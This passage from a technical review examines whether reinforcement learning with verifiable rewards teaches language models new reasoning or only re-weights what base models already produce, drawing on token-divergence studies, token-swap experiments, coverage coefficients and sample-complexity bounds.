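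The repair is incomplete, though, because the formal definition in the same section is still a set of individual completions, and the proofs in the appendix still follow one sequence of tokens. Tasks with many valid answers also remain a problem if each answer forms its own class. If a model solves a graph-colouring puzzle 10% of the time, and its successes are spread evenly over 1,000 valid colourings, each colouring has a probability of 10⁻⁴. That is below the cutoff of 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ that 8,192 samples would justify, so the model would have no support on the puzzle despite its 10% success rate.

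Grouping responses by answer also discards the reasoning. If the base model finds an answer by trying every case and the trained model derives it with algebra, the two responses belong to the same class. The comparison would count the solution as preserved, even though training had produced a different method. It would also not detect the loss of a method if another one still reached the answer. This is a substantial concession for a paper that originally claimed RLVR cannot discover new ways of reasoning.

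In the October 2026 version, the unit is the question. A question enters a model's observed success set when at least one of the model's sampled responses to it passes the check. The definition now matches what has always been reported in the tables, and it handles the graph-colouring puzzle correctly because it adds up all the valid colourings. The 3/k rule also fits, since a run of k failures puts an upper bound on the model's total probability of success on a question.

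Judging only whether a model solves the puzzle ignores variety among its correct answers. A model that can produce a thousand correct colourings and one that repeats a single correct colouring both succeed. Success also depends more visibly on the checker. In a palindrome task, the base model sometimes put spaces between the letters, as in "k h g a g h k", and Wu and colleagues removed the spaces before checking. A stricter checker would have rejected those responses, and training that only taught the model to omit the spaces could have seemed to expand what it can solve.

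The change also removes any guarantee that the trained model's set lies inside the base model's. An appendix to the October version shows that reweighting alone can move a question past the cutoff. If the base model solves a question once in 100,000 attempts, a tilt with β = 5 raises that rate to about 1 in 675. With 8,192 samples, the base model would have about an 8% chance of at least one success, and the tilted model would be almost certain to have one. The comparison would most likely count the question as newly solved, even though the tilt only made responses that the base model could already write more likely. How RLVR would find such rare successes is a question of how many responses it would have to sample.

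## The case that reinforcement learning only re-ranks likely next tokens

Applying the cutoff to single tokens avoids the problem that every long response is improbable. At most positions, a model has only a few plausible next tokens, and researchers can read their probabilities from the softmax without sampling.

To test the token-level claim, researchers give the base model and the trained model the same prompt and the same partial response. They then take the trained model's most probable next token and look up its rank and probability under the base model. If that probability is above δ, the claim holds at that position. A high rank alone is weaker evidence, because the second-ranked token has a probability of at most 0.2% when the first has 99.8%.

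### Token shifts in chat models

This method predates RLVR. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared Llama-2 with its chat version, which Meta had tuned on example answers and human preferences. The chat model answered 1,000 queries, always taking its most probable token, and the base model then ranked each of those tokens given the same preceding text. The token was the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

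The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" or the start of a disclaimer. The two models also grew more alike as a response went on. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a style of answering, while the knowledge comes from the base model.

That conclusion does not apply well to mathematics, where a connecting word can determine what the model does next. After writing "But", the model may go back and find an error. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics shifts logical words such as "But" and "So", and changes token ranks much less than supervised fine-tuning does.

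### Where RLVR changes the next token

*Sparse but Critical*, a March 2026 study from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, gives the most detailed measurements. It compares Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR-trained versions, called SimpleRL and DAPO after their training recipes. DAPO has no KL penalty and allows larger updates. Each trained model wrote 32 responses to every problem in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and the team compared its next-token distribution with the base model's at every position.

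The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which is the mean KL divergence of the two distributions from their average. It is zero when the distributions are identical and at its maximum, log 2 (about 0.69), when they have no token in common. In the study, a position counts as high-divergence if its JS divergence exceeds 0.1.

Reinforcement learning hardly changed the next-token distribution at most positions. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The average divergence was highest at the start of a response and rose again slightly towards the end. Qwen3-8B, trained for nearly twice as many steps as the team's smaller Qwen2.5 model, showed a similar pattern. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning changed the distribution at many more positions.

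At about 30% of the high-divergence positions, the trained model's top token was already the base model's top token, so the two models differed only in the probabilities they assigned. The trained model's top token was among the base model's top three at over 80% of these positions for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. The base model gave a probability below 0.01 to about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions and to almost none of SimpleRL's. The team interprets this as training selecting among tokens the base model already favored rather than introducing new ones.

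Five per cent can add up over a long response. Responses in one of the study's DAPO experiments ran to roughly 3,500 tokens. If one position in ten were high-divergence, a response would have 350 of them, and at about 17 the trained model's most likely token would be one that the base model gave a probability below 1%. Choosing all 17 of those tokens would multiply the response's probability under the base model by less than 10⁻³⁴. At a δ of 0.01, the token-level claim can therefore hold for the great majority of DAPO's tokens and still fail somewhere in almost every response. The team says that these rare promotions may matter for reasoning and notes that they are more common in the stronger models.

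### How a training setting changes the share of unlikely tokens

DAPO and similar algorithms limit how much one round of training can change a token's probability. They divide the token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the response. Once this ratio passes an upper limit, that round no longer raises the probability of a token in a correct response. The limit is usually 1.2, but DAPO's "clip-higher" setting raises it to 1.28.

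Because the limit is a ratio, it restricts rare tokens most. With a limit of 1.2, a token at 50% can rise to 60% in one round, but a token at 0.1% can rise only to 0.12%. At the maximum rate, the rare token would need about 35 rounds to reach 50%, or about 26 with a limit of 1.28. These counts are rough, because updates on other tokens and responses also change the rare token's probability.

*Sparse but Critical* compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with both settings. The higher limit substantially increased the share of high-divergence positions where the new top token had a very low base probability. Training with it also overrode the base model more often where the base model had been confident. The lower limit changed fewer positions but changed the most affected ones more strongly. So the share of unlikely tokens depends partly on a setting the developer chooses, and a figure from one recipe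 doesn't describe reinforcement learning in general.

*Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLRT, a method that encourages exploration by giving some tokens more credit than others. RLRT gives a copy of the model a correct solution, then measures the probability this informed copy assigns to each token in the model's own correct responses. Tokens that are less likely under the informed copy than under the model get extra credit. Kim and colleagues call this "valuable exploration" because the extra credit goes only to choices in responses that were correct. On AIME 2024, RLRT raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base from 10.4% to 27.9%, compared with 19.8% for a standard algorithm. The gain doesn't show that training promoted tokens that were unlikely under the base model, because a token that is less likely under the informed copy can still be a likely choice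 for the model itself.

### Swapping tokens between the two models

*Sparse but Critical* tests whether these few changed positions account for the whole gain by generating responses with both models together. In the forward version, the base model generates the response, but the trained model samples the next token wherever the divergence exceeds a threshold. After a set number of these interventions, the base model finishes alone. In the reverse version, the trained model generates the response and the base model intervenes.

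| Trained model, AIME 2024 | Direction | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Forward | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Forward | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Reverse | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of interventions grew, so the gain did not come from any single token. When the team inserted the DAPO model's tokens at random positions instead, accuracy rose much more slowly. In the reverse runs, the base model's tokens made the solution go wrong, even though most were sensible and a human reader would often have found them interchangeable with the DAPO model's.

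Part of the forward result is guaranteed. With a threshold of zero, every token on which the two models differ would come from the trained model, so the mixture would be identical to the trained model. The study's appendix proves a related bound for a version of the rule that uses KL divergence. The mixture's KL divergence from the trained model is at most the threshold times the average number of tokens left to the base model. It isn't surprising, then, that accuracy recovers, but it is surprising how few tokens this takes.

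In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) ran a swap experiment in which both models always take their top token, and the trained model's choice replaces the base model's wherever they disagree. They report that this reproduces the trained model's accuracy exactly and treat the result as evidence of cause. But the design guarantees an exact match. Where the models agree, the base model writes the trained model's token anyway, so the finished text is the trained model's own response, word for word.

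In another, more informative experiment, they replaced the base model's token with the trained model's only where the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, whether or not the two agreed. This rule applied to between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens. It matched the trained model's accuracy for one of four pairs, came close for another and improved substantially on the base model for the other two. The base model's entropy therefore identifies most of the positions where the choice of token matters, but the trained model is still needed to choose the token.

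### The first token of a response

In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B in two ways, either on mathematics or on instructions with checkable constraints, such as avoiding exclamation marks. They then compared each trained model with its base model on text the base model had written, recording both models' 64 most probable tokens at every position. At the 10% of positions where the two models diverged most, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three 89.3% to 99.4% of the time, depending on the model, the training and the benchmark.

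The highest of these figures are weak evidence for re-ranking. In the setting with 99.4%, only 0.1% of all positions had a divergence above 0.1, so nearly all of the selected tenth had barely changed. Mathematics training of the same model changed more positions on AIME problems, and the figure there was lower, at 91.8%.

The largest changes by far were at the first token, where the average divergence on AIME was 9.8 to 106.7 times that in the body of the response. Instruction training made "Answer" the most probable first token on these problems, whereas mathematics training led to openings such as "To" and "Alright". The instruction-trained models' most probable first token had a median rank of 14.5 and an average probability of 1.9% in one base model, and a median rank of 18 and an average probability of 0.4% in the other. These are exceptions to the idea that training promotes only the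 base model's second most probable token.

Wei and colleagues then tested whether the opening itself matters by forcing it, without further training. They measured the share of problems a model solved at least once in 32 attempts. This share rose for both model families when they made the instruction-trained models open with the base model's preferred token or with a step-by-step phrase. The opposite intervention, forcing the direct-answer opening, made Qwen3-8B-Base solve fewer problems but was harmless or even helpful for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

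The experiment used a single training run per configuration, so it can't show how much results vary between runs. But after instruction training, Qwen3-8B-Base failed every sampled attempt on 64.1% of mathematics prompts, up from 20.3%. Changing only the opening recovered some of the lost problems, so a shift at one position can change which questions a model solves within a sampling budget, even if its later behaviour stays much the same.

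### Steering a base model with a few tokens

Other studies leave the base model's parameters unchanged and intervene while it generates text. All report large gains from small interventions, but the interventions differ in how much information they supply.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gives the base model the least help. It finds that making the model begin its answer with two chosen tokens can be enough for it to nearly match the version trained with reinforcement learning. Two fixed tokens can't contain the solution to a particular problem, so the base model must produce the solution itself. This is strong evidence that some RLVR gains come from getting the model to start its answer in the right way.

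*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activations to encourage one type of reasoning step. Steering about 5% to 12% of tokens closed most of the gap between base models and models trained with reinforcement learning. The paper argues that a few vectors can't carry enough information to produce correct answers directly, and concludes that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

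In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters replaces about 8% of the tokens written by a base model with 0.6 billion. With these replacements, the small model recovers most of the large one's performance and outperforms its own post-trained version. This does not show that the small model had the large one's ability all along, because the large model's choices supply a good deal of outside knowledge. Swap experiments in which the RL-trained model chooses the tokens have the same limitation, since those choices can introduce whatever it learned in training.

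### Who wrote the text so far

All the measurements of rank and divergence are conditional on a partial response that some model has already written. The main studies differ in which model wrote it:

| Study | Author of the text so far | Positions counted | Trained model's token among the base model's top choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Chat model | All | Top 3 at 92.2% |
| *Sparse but Critical* | RL-trained model | JS divergence above 0.1 | Top 3 at over 80% (DAPO) or over 90% (SimpleRL) |
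| Akgül and colleagues | Base model | All | Top 5 at 99.88% or more |
| Wei and colleagues | Base model | Tenth with the largest divergence | Top 3 at 89.3% to 99.4% |

The third row comes from the study's table, where the trained model's top token falls outside the base model's top five at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions. According to the study's text, however, this never happened. Even the higher rate is only about one token in 800.

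When the trained model wrote the text, a high base probability for the next token shows that the base model could continue from that point, but not that it would get there. By token 2,000, the text may contain dozens of choices that the base model would usually have made differently. When the base model wrote the text, we know it can reach each point, but the comparison leaves out points that only the trained model reaches. Only the first token avoids this problem, because neither model has written anything yet, and it is also where Wei and colleagues found the promoted tokens with the lowest base probability.

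If each of a response's T tokens has a probability above δ, the whole response is only guaranteed a probability above δ^T. The swap experiments give a rough estimate of how much this matters in practice. In the forward DAPO run on AIME 2024, the trained model drew an average of 410 tokens per response, including 130 that matched the base model's choice, all at positions where the JS divergence between the two models exceeded 0.08. The KL divergence between two distributions is at least twice their JS divergence, and it adds up along a response, so the mixture of the two models was at least 410 × 0.16, or about 66 nats, from the base model.

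Filtering the base model's responses for correctness would shift their distribution that far only on a question the base model solves about once in 10²⁸ attempts, but its average accuracy on this benchmark was 8%. The DAPO mixture therefore moved much further from the base model than filtering would have, even though the base model still chose 88% of the tokens. The same calculation for SimpleRL gives a minimum shift of only 4.5 nats, which filtering could explain.

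Much of a large divergence could still come from wording rather than better or different reasoning, since many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable.

### Two conclusions from the same result

Akgül and colleagues conclude from their measurements that reinforcement learning selects among options the base model already has and doesn't add capabilities. They support this with a training method that uses no reinforcement learning. It takes a few hundred of the base model's responses and trains only at positions where the model is uncertain, favouring tokens from correct responses over tokens from wrong ones. They report that it matches or exceeds full RLVR at about a thousandth of the cost. This suggests that RLVR is an expensive way to make the change. But the cheaper method also uses information about which responses are correct, so its success doesn't show that the base model had nothing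 to learn.

The same token results can also support the argument that training builds new sequences from tokens that were already likely under the base model. *Sparse but Critical* gives some support to both readings, because it describes the improved solutions as accessible to the base model but also finds that a few early changes can lead to entirely different lines of reasoning.

A chess player who always narrows the choice to two moves, one of them the best, and then tosses a coin would find the best move forty times in a row in about one game in a trillion. If training then taught the player to choose correctly every time, someone checking one move at a time would see only re-ranking, because every move was already a candidate, but someone watching whole games would see play that the player had practically never produced before.

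Both descriptions of the chess player are accurate, and we can't tell from token ranks which one better describes a language model's reasoning. If the base model often completes the same line of reasoning in other words, training has mainly made it more reliable. If the base model can perform each step but almost never puts the steps together, training has taught it to combine them. Composition experiments are designed to detect this second case. In both cases, the trained model's next token would usually be near the top of the base model's list.

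## The case for treating low probability as a cost

The chess player in the example above would need about a trillion games to play a perfect one by chance. The fourth position in the dispute is that a number like this answers the question. Two quantities of very different sizes then matter: how many samples it takes to find a good response, and how far training must move the model to make such responses reliable.

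### Samples and nats

If the base model's total probability of success on a prompt is p, the first success takes 1/p independent attempts on average. The chance of at least one success is about 63% after 1/p attempts and about 95% after 3/p. If p is one in a million and responses are 5,000 tokens long, finding one correct response to one question takes an average of 5 billion tokens.

The other cost is the distance from the base model. Suppose training succeeds completely, so that the trained model π writes only correct responses. For each of those, q(y|x) equals p times the base model's probability of y given that it succeeds. Putting this into the KL divergence gives

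KL(π‖q) = ln(1/p) + KL(π‖q conditioned on success)

The last term is never negative, so a policy that always succeeds has a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p) nats from the base model. The base model conditioned on success, which is the limit of the exponential tilt, achieves this minimum. If the base model succeeds one time in a million, the minimum is 13.8 nats for certain success and 6.2 nats for a 50% success rate.

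| Base success probability | Average samples to the first success | Least KL to make success certain | The same, per token over 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 0.0014 nats |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 13.8 nats | 0.0028 nats |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion | 27.6 nats | 0.0055 nats |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10⁵⁰ | 115 nats | 0.023 nats |

From the first row to the last, the number of samples grows by a factor of 10⁴⁷ and the KL by a factor of about 17. A KL limit of 115 nats allows a training run to move to a response with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ under the base model, but it doesn't help the run find that response.

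### Small drift per token, large change per response

The KL divergence between two models' responses is the sum of the divergences between their next-token distributions, averaged over responses that the trained model writes. Many tiny differences can therefore add up over a long response.

Suppose a response consists of 5,000 tokens, each a toss of a fair coin, and success means at least 2,668 heads. That happens about once in a million responses. If training raises the chance of heads on every toss from 50% to 54%, the success rate rises to about 82%. The drift is 0.0032 nats per token, so someone comparing the two models one token at a time would see very little difference, but it adds up to 16 nats over the response.

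The same change can also be concentrated in a few tokens. If success depends on twenty particular tokens, each with a base probability of one half, the base model succeeds about once in a million attempts. Making those twenty tokens certain adds 13.9 nats of KL, even if the other 4,980 tokens don't change at all. This large change at 0.4% of positions has the same average as a small change at every position, about 0.003 nats per token. A low per-token KL in a training log is therefore no evidence that the model's whole responses have stayed close to the base model's.

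### Coverage over responses and over tokens

Coverage puts these costs into a single property of the base model. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define it by comparing the base model q with π\*, the best model under a KL penalty, which is the exponential tilt. They give one coefficient for sequences and one for tokens:

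- C_seq is the largest value of π\*(y|x)/q(y|x) over all prompts and whole responses.
- C_tok is the largest value of the same ratio for a single next token, over all prompts, partial responses and tokens.

A large coefficient C_seq means poor coverage. With a reward of 0 or 1, C_seq is the factor by which the tilt multiplies the probability of each correct response on the hardest prompt. As the penalty weakens, this factor approaches 1/p, where p is the base model's probability of answering that prompt correctly. This limit is also the average number of samples the base model needs to produce its first correct response.

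The two coefficients can differ exponentially. If the only correct response has T tokens and the base model gives each one probability one half, C_tok is at most 2, while C_seq approaches 2^T, which is about a million for T = 20.

C_tok can be larger than C_seq because it also covers partial responses that a good model would avoid. Suppose half of the base model's openings always lead to a correct answer, and the other half do so only if the next token is a particular one with a one-in-a-million probability. Overall accuracy is about 50%, so C_seq is about 2. But after a bad opening, the ideal model would raise that token's probability almost a millionfold, and C_tok includes this increase.

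Both coefficients also depend on the single worst case. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) replace the maximum with a probability. Their coverage profile at N is the probability that a response y drawn from a good distribution π is at least N times as likely under π as under the base model q, meaning π(y|x)/q(y|x) ≥ N. They prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the best one. For reinforcement learning, they write only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

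Chen and colleagues also bound the profile using KL. The profile at N is at most KL(π‖q)/ln(N/e), so about exp(KL/shortfall) samples are enough to come within a given shortfall of π's success rate. They show that even a model with one adjustable parameter, fitted to n examples, can have a KL of at least T/(4n) for responses of T tokens. On its own, the bound is therefore discouraging for long responses, since the number of samples it gives can grow exponentially with length.

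Long responses need not mean poor coverage, though. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL at the end of training rose linearly with length, but the coverage profile did not rise. This can happen because KL is an average of log-ratios, and a few extreme ones can dominate it. If 1% of good responses are e¹⁰⁰⁰ times rarer under the base model and the rest are about as common as they should be, the KL is about 10 nats, yet sampling the base model easily finds the other 99%. Their main theorem is that, in pre-training, next-token prediction improves coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and without the same dependence on length.

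Foster and colleagues call coverage a form of hidden knowledge, and *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the same phrase for a setting with no outside checker. The paper defines "sharpening" as shifting a model towards the responses it is most certain about. Earlier successes with self-improvement suggest that these responses are often better, but finding them can take a lot of computation.

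Greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest token at each step, can miss the likeliest whole sequence. Suppose a model starts with A 60% of the time and then picks evenly among ten continuations. The other 40% of the time, it starts with B and always continues in the same way. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a response with a probability of 6%, while the likeliest response starts with B and has a probability of 40%. For this reason, *Self-Improvement in Language Models* treats greedy decoding and beam search as heuristics for sharpening over whole sequences.

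### What any sampling method must pay

An algorithm spends two resources, samples from a model and rewards from the checker. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound on samples for every algorithm in their framework. The algorithm may draw responses from the base model or from any other model in the class, and may choose each draw in light of earlier results. It learns about a response only by drawing it. If the algorithm is to work on every problem with C_seq up to some value C, then it must either request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw, up to a constant factor, at least

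min(C, e^(β/2), e^(d/(2β²)))

samples. Here d is the number of features that describe a response, and β is the inverse penalty weight used above. Some cap in β is unavoidable, because with rewards between 0 and 1 a tilt never multiplies a probability by more than e^β.

The proof uses a single prompt with many possible responses, only one of which is good, and the algorithm doesn't know which. It can either sample the base model about C times until the good response turns up, or guess at models in the class until one makes that response likely, which takes a number of guesses exponential in d.

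Rewards are a different matter. Foster and colleagues point to an earlier algorithm, XPO, whose number of reward requests doesn't depend on coverage at all, though nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps both costs near their limits for this class of models:

1. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model but sends a pair to the checker only if its features differ from those of the pairs already checked.
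2. It fits a reward model to the results.
3. It draws from the base model again and keeps responses with probabilities that favour a high predicted reward, ignoring predictions in directions that the checked pairs cover badly.

Only the number of samples, not the number of checks, grows with C_seq. However, unlike an RLVR-trained model, the resulting system still filters the base model's output, so each answer can take about C_seq samples.

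Foster and colleagues also prove that some filtering of this kind is hard to avoid. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm that explores only with models from the class can keep both its rewards and its running time polynomial, even if the running time is allowed to grow with e^β.

Another of their algorithms, MTSS, replaces C_seq with C_tok. It works backwards from the last token and restarts generation from chosen partial responses. For the twenty-token example, this would reduce a million to a small power of 2. But MTSS relies on the strong assumption that the ideal tilted model is itself a linear softmax over known features at every token, even after a wrong beginning. When the reward comes only at the end, the features must therefore make the value of a partial response easy to learn, which is most of the difficulty.

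### The likelihood quantile

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) looks at how the success probability varies across prompts instead of using a single coefficient, which can't describe a base model that solves most prompts easily and a few almost never.

The model writes exactly T tokens from a vocabulary of size V, and each prompt x has one correct response, y\*(x). A token's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as if every layer of a network except the last were frozen. The setup also assumes a margin γ, meaning that some unit-length weight vector scores the correct next token at least γ above every alternative whenever the text so far is correct. A smaller margin makes the problem harder.

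For a share u between 0 and 1, the likelihood quantile is

LQ(u) = the largest α such that at most a share u of prompts have q(y\*(x)|x) ≤ α

If prompts are ordered from hardest to easiest for the base model, LQ(u) is its success probability a share u of the way along. Strictly, it is the least upper bound of the values α for which the base model succeeds with probability at least α on at least a share 1 − u of prompts. Suppose the base model succeeds with probability 0.2 on 90% of prompts, one in a million on 7%, and 10⁻⁴⁰ on the remaining 3%. Then LQ(0.15) is 0.2, LQ(0.05) is one in a million, and LQ(0.01) is 10⁻⁴⁰. An error rate of 15% is therefore easy to reach, 5% takes a lot of compute, and 1% calls for another method.

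The token-level version replaces the probability of the whole response with that of its least likely token:

LQ_tok(u) = the largest α such that at most a share u of prompts have min_t q(y\*_t|x, y\*_1, …, y\*_{t−1}) ≤ α

Unlike C_tok, LQ_tok covers only correct partial responses, so it is never smaller than LQ. The product rule that separates the thresholds ε and δ also gives a lower bound on LQ, LQ(u) ≥ LQ_tok(u)^T. For a model that guesses uniformly, LQ is V^(−T) and LQ_tok is 1/V. With 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 32, LQ is about 10⁻¹⁹³ and LQ_tok is 1/32.

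Real mathematics problems have many correct write-ups, so the probability of one exact sequence is much lower than the probability of solving the problem. The numbers fit real problems better if each "token" stands for a step of the solution, however it is worded.

### One reward per response, or one per token

Outcome rewards, the kind described so far, score only the whole response. The most efficient outcome-reward algorithm that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu analyse is a variant of policy gradient. The current model writes a response. If it is wrong, the algorithm draws up to m more and stops at the first correct one. Each of these is equally likely to come from the base model or to consist of uniformly random tokens. The algorithm then raises the probability of the correct response and makes no update for wrong ones.

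With m at about 1/LQ(u), and up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm reaches an average error of u after about

(1/γ²) × (1/LQ(u) + 1/u)

reward checks. The random half of the draws means that m never has to exceed about V^T. The two terms add because the algorithm pays for the extra draws only when the current model fails. It sees about 1/(γ²u) prompts, but the expected number of failures is only about 1/γ². A simpler version with one draw per prompt needs the product of the two terms.

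A matching lower bound holds for any learner with outcome rewards. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu construct a base model and a set of features for which every learner needs about 1/(γ²LQ(u)) checks on some problem. The learner may consult the base model freely and check any responses it chooses. Queries to a learned reward model also count as checks, so training a substitute checker doesn't avoid the bound.

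A process reward changes the search. After each token, the checker reports whether the response so far matches the beginning of the correct one. When the current model fails, the algorithm now builds a correct response piece by piece, drawing candidates for the first token until the checker accepts one, then moving on to the second. The number of checks falls to about

(1/γ²) × (T/LQ_tok(u) + 1/u)

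A combination lock with four dials of ten digits takes up to 10,000 tries if it opens only on the full combination, but at most 40 if each dial clicks at the right digit. Process rewards similarly give feedback during a response, while outcome rewards score only the whole response. In the worst case, switching from outcome to process rewards reduces the first term from V^T to TV, where T is the response length in tokens and V is the number of choices per token. The term then grows linearly with response length instead of exponentially. With 128 tokens and 32 choices, it falls from about 10¹⁹³ to 4,096.

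This process reward is more informative than most real ones. It shows whether the response is still on the one correct path, whereas a proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but the step may not help complete the proof. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume that an accurate process reward is available and leave open how to learn one.

They tested the contrast between outcome and process rewards on an artificial task with 128 tokens, 32 choices per token and 32 clusters of prompts. After pre-training, the correct response had a probability below 10⁻¹² in four of the clusters. They then trained with ordinary on-policy policy gradient for 4,000 steps of 1,024 responses each. Outcome rewards didn't raise the probability in any of the four clusters, while process rewards raised the average across them. The failure of outcome rewards is expected, because each cluster received only about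 128,000 attempts. But it shows that learning the other 28 clusters with the same shared weights didn't help with these four.

### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, for their class of models, no pre-training method can guarantee a success probability of, say, one in a thousand on every hard prompt. Such a guarantee would let outcome rewards complete the training with little compute. With fewer than about 1/(γ²u) labelled examples, some problem exists on which LQ(u) is no better than random guessing. Given more examples, stochastic gradient descent with adaptive step sizes already reaches an error of about u without reinforcement learning.

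In the worst case, then, the base model either has learned a prompt or knows nothing useful about it, so outcome rewards can't improve it further with a practical number of samples. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base model barrier. Process rewards get past it and require fewer labelled examples than pre-training with a constant step size. But Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu acknowledge that combining process rewards with pre-training still doesn't beat pre-training with adaptive steps on the same number of examples.

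Real base models don't look like the worst case. Those that overtook their RLVR-trained versions at large k must have solved many questions in a small fraction of samples. Outcome rewards can help on those questions.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu drew 64 responses to each of 500 mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B-Base and from its post-trained version, Qwen3-8B. The post-trained model had the higher likelihood quantile for large u, but both quantiles were zero below some value of u. They take this as a sign that post-training did not extend the model's support. The sample is too small for that conclusion, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts about half the time. Zero quantiles for both models also don't show that they failed on the same problems.

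Unlike standard RLVR, the algorithms above keep sampling from the original base model. The guarantee is weaker for fully on-policy training, where every response comes from the current model. If the base model's average accuracy is 30%, training produces a model that nearly always succeeds on at least 30% of prompts, minus a small allowance. The number of updates this takes grows only linearly with response length. But a model that always succeeds on 30% of prompts and always fails on the rest still has 30% average accuracy, so this result alone doesn't guarantee any improvement.

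### Response length once the direction is known

A low-probability success can be hard to learn from as well as hard to find. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, study the learning step on a single prompt, for any model whose token probabilities change smoothly enough with its parameters.

They compare the average direction in parameter space that makes correct responses more likely with the average direction that does so for wrong ones. The difference is the "Gradient Gap". Let a_k measure how well update k points along the gap, η_k its step size and J_k the success rate before it. If J₀ is above zero and the steps are small enough, then after K updates

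J_K ≥ J₀ / (J₀ + (1 − J₀)e^(−M/2))

where M is the sum of η_k × a_k over the updates with positive a_k. Equivalently, the log-odds of success rise by at least M/2. Going from one in a million to one half therefore takes an M of at most 27.6, which is twice the 13.8 nats found earlier.

Response length affects the number of updates by limiting the step size. In the simplified form that Suk and Duan use to compare algorithms, the step size η_k can be at most about a_k(1 − J_k)/T, where T is the typical length, so doubling the length halves the largest permitted step. If a_k stays about the same, the number of updates grows like T × ln(1/p). Even when p falls exponentially with length, ln(1/p) grows only linearly, so the number of updates grows roughly as T².

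This is consistent with the exponential lower bound for outcome rewards, because Suk and Duan take the quality of each update's direction as given. An algorithm that must estimate the direction from samples needs correct responses to average over, which occur once in 1/p attempts.

Even with exact averages, low success rates slow training. The ordinary policy gradient equals the Gradient Gap multiplied by J(1 − J), where J is the success rate. At a success rate of one in a million, its steps are therefore about a million times smaller than the gap alone would give. GRPO, a standard RLVR algorithm, divides by the standard deviation of the reward, so its steps are about a thousand times smaller.

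Suk and Duan also construct a case in which every update points in a useful direction, but too large a constant step size drives the success rate to zero. The step size at which this happens shrinks as the maximum length grows. They suggest this is why dividing by response length, as GRPO does, makes training more stable.

### What each theorem covers

The results are easy to apply too broadly, because some hold for every method but others only for one algorithm, and all the results about training assume simplified or well-behaved models.

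| Result | Methods covered | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues: samples grow with C_seq | Every algorithm in their sampling framework, in the worst case | Linear softmax over whole responses |
| Foster and colleagues: samples polynomial in C_tok | MTSS only | Linear softmax at each token, with the ideal model in the class |
| Chen and colleagues: the coverage profile decides success | Best-of-N sampling | Any model |
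| Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu: checks grow with 1/LQ | Every learner with outcome rewards, in the worst case | Linear softmax at each token, with a margin |
| Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu: checks grow with T/LQ_tok | One policy-gradient variant with process rewards | The same |
| Suk and Duan: permitted step size shrinks with length | Policy-gradient updates whose direction is good enough | Models with bounded, smooth token gradients |

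The lower bounds show that some problems require many samples, but not whether a given mathematics benchmark is one of them. In the hardest problems that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu construct, a learner can master all the easier prompts without getting any better at the rest. A language model's prompts have much more in common. Practice on short problems might raise the success rate on long ones before training reaches them, in which case a low p at the start of training would overstate how many samples a hard question needs.

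## Whether training can raise a response that was never sampled

Training on short problems can help a model with long ones only if updates on the responses it samples also change the probabilities of responses it doesn't sample. But the sequence-level proofs require that a response never sampled in training gains no probability, or too little to matter. Wu and colleagues' two bounds for responses below a cutoff are too loose to establish this, and their proofs show what is missing.

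### A bound from the KL budget

Theorem 2.5 in version 1 uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the probability of a response y′, whether or not training ever sampled it. If the base model gives y′ a probability of at most τ, and the current model is within a KL divergence of δ nats from the base model, then the current model gives y′ a probability of at most τ + √(2δ). The next tilt can multiply that by up to e^β, which makes the bound e^β(τ + √(2δ)). Wu and colleagues need this to be small, but at δ = 0.5 the square root alone equals 1, so the bound rules nothing out at any setting of β. With β = 1, it already exceeds 1 at δ = 0.07.

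The budget δ covers the whole response, so half a nat over 5,000 tokens averages 0.0001 nats per token. In the token-swapping experiment, the mixture of the DAPO model and its base model was at least 66 nats from the base model.

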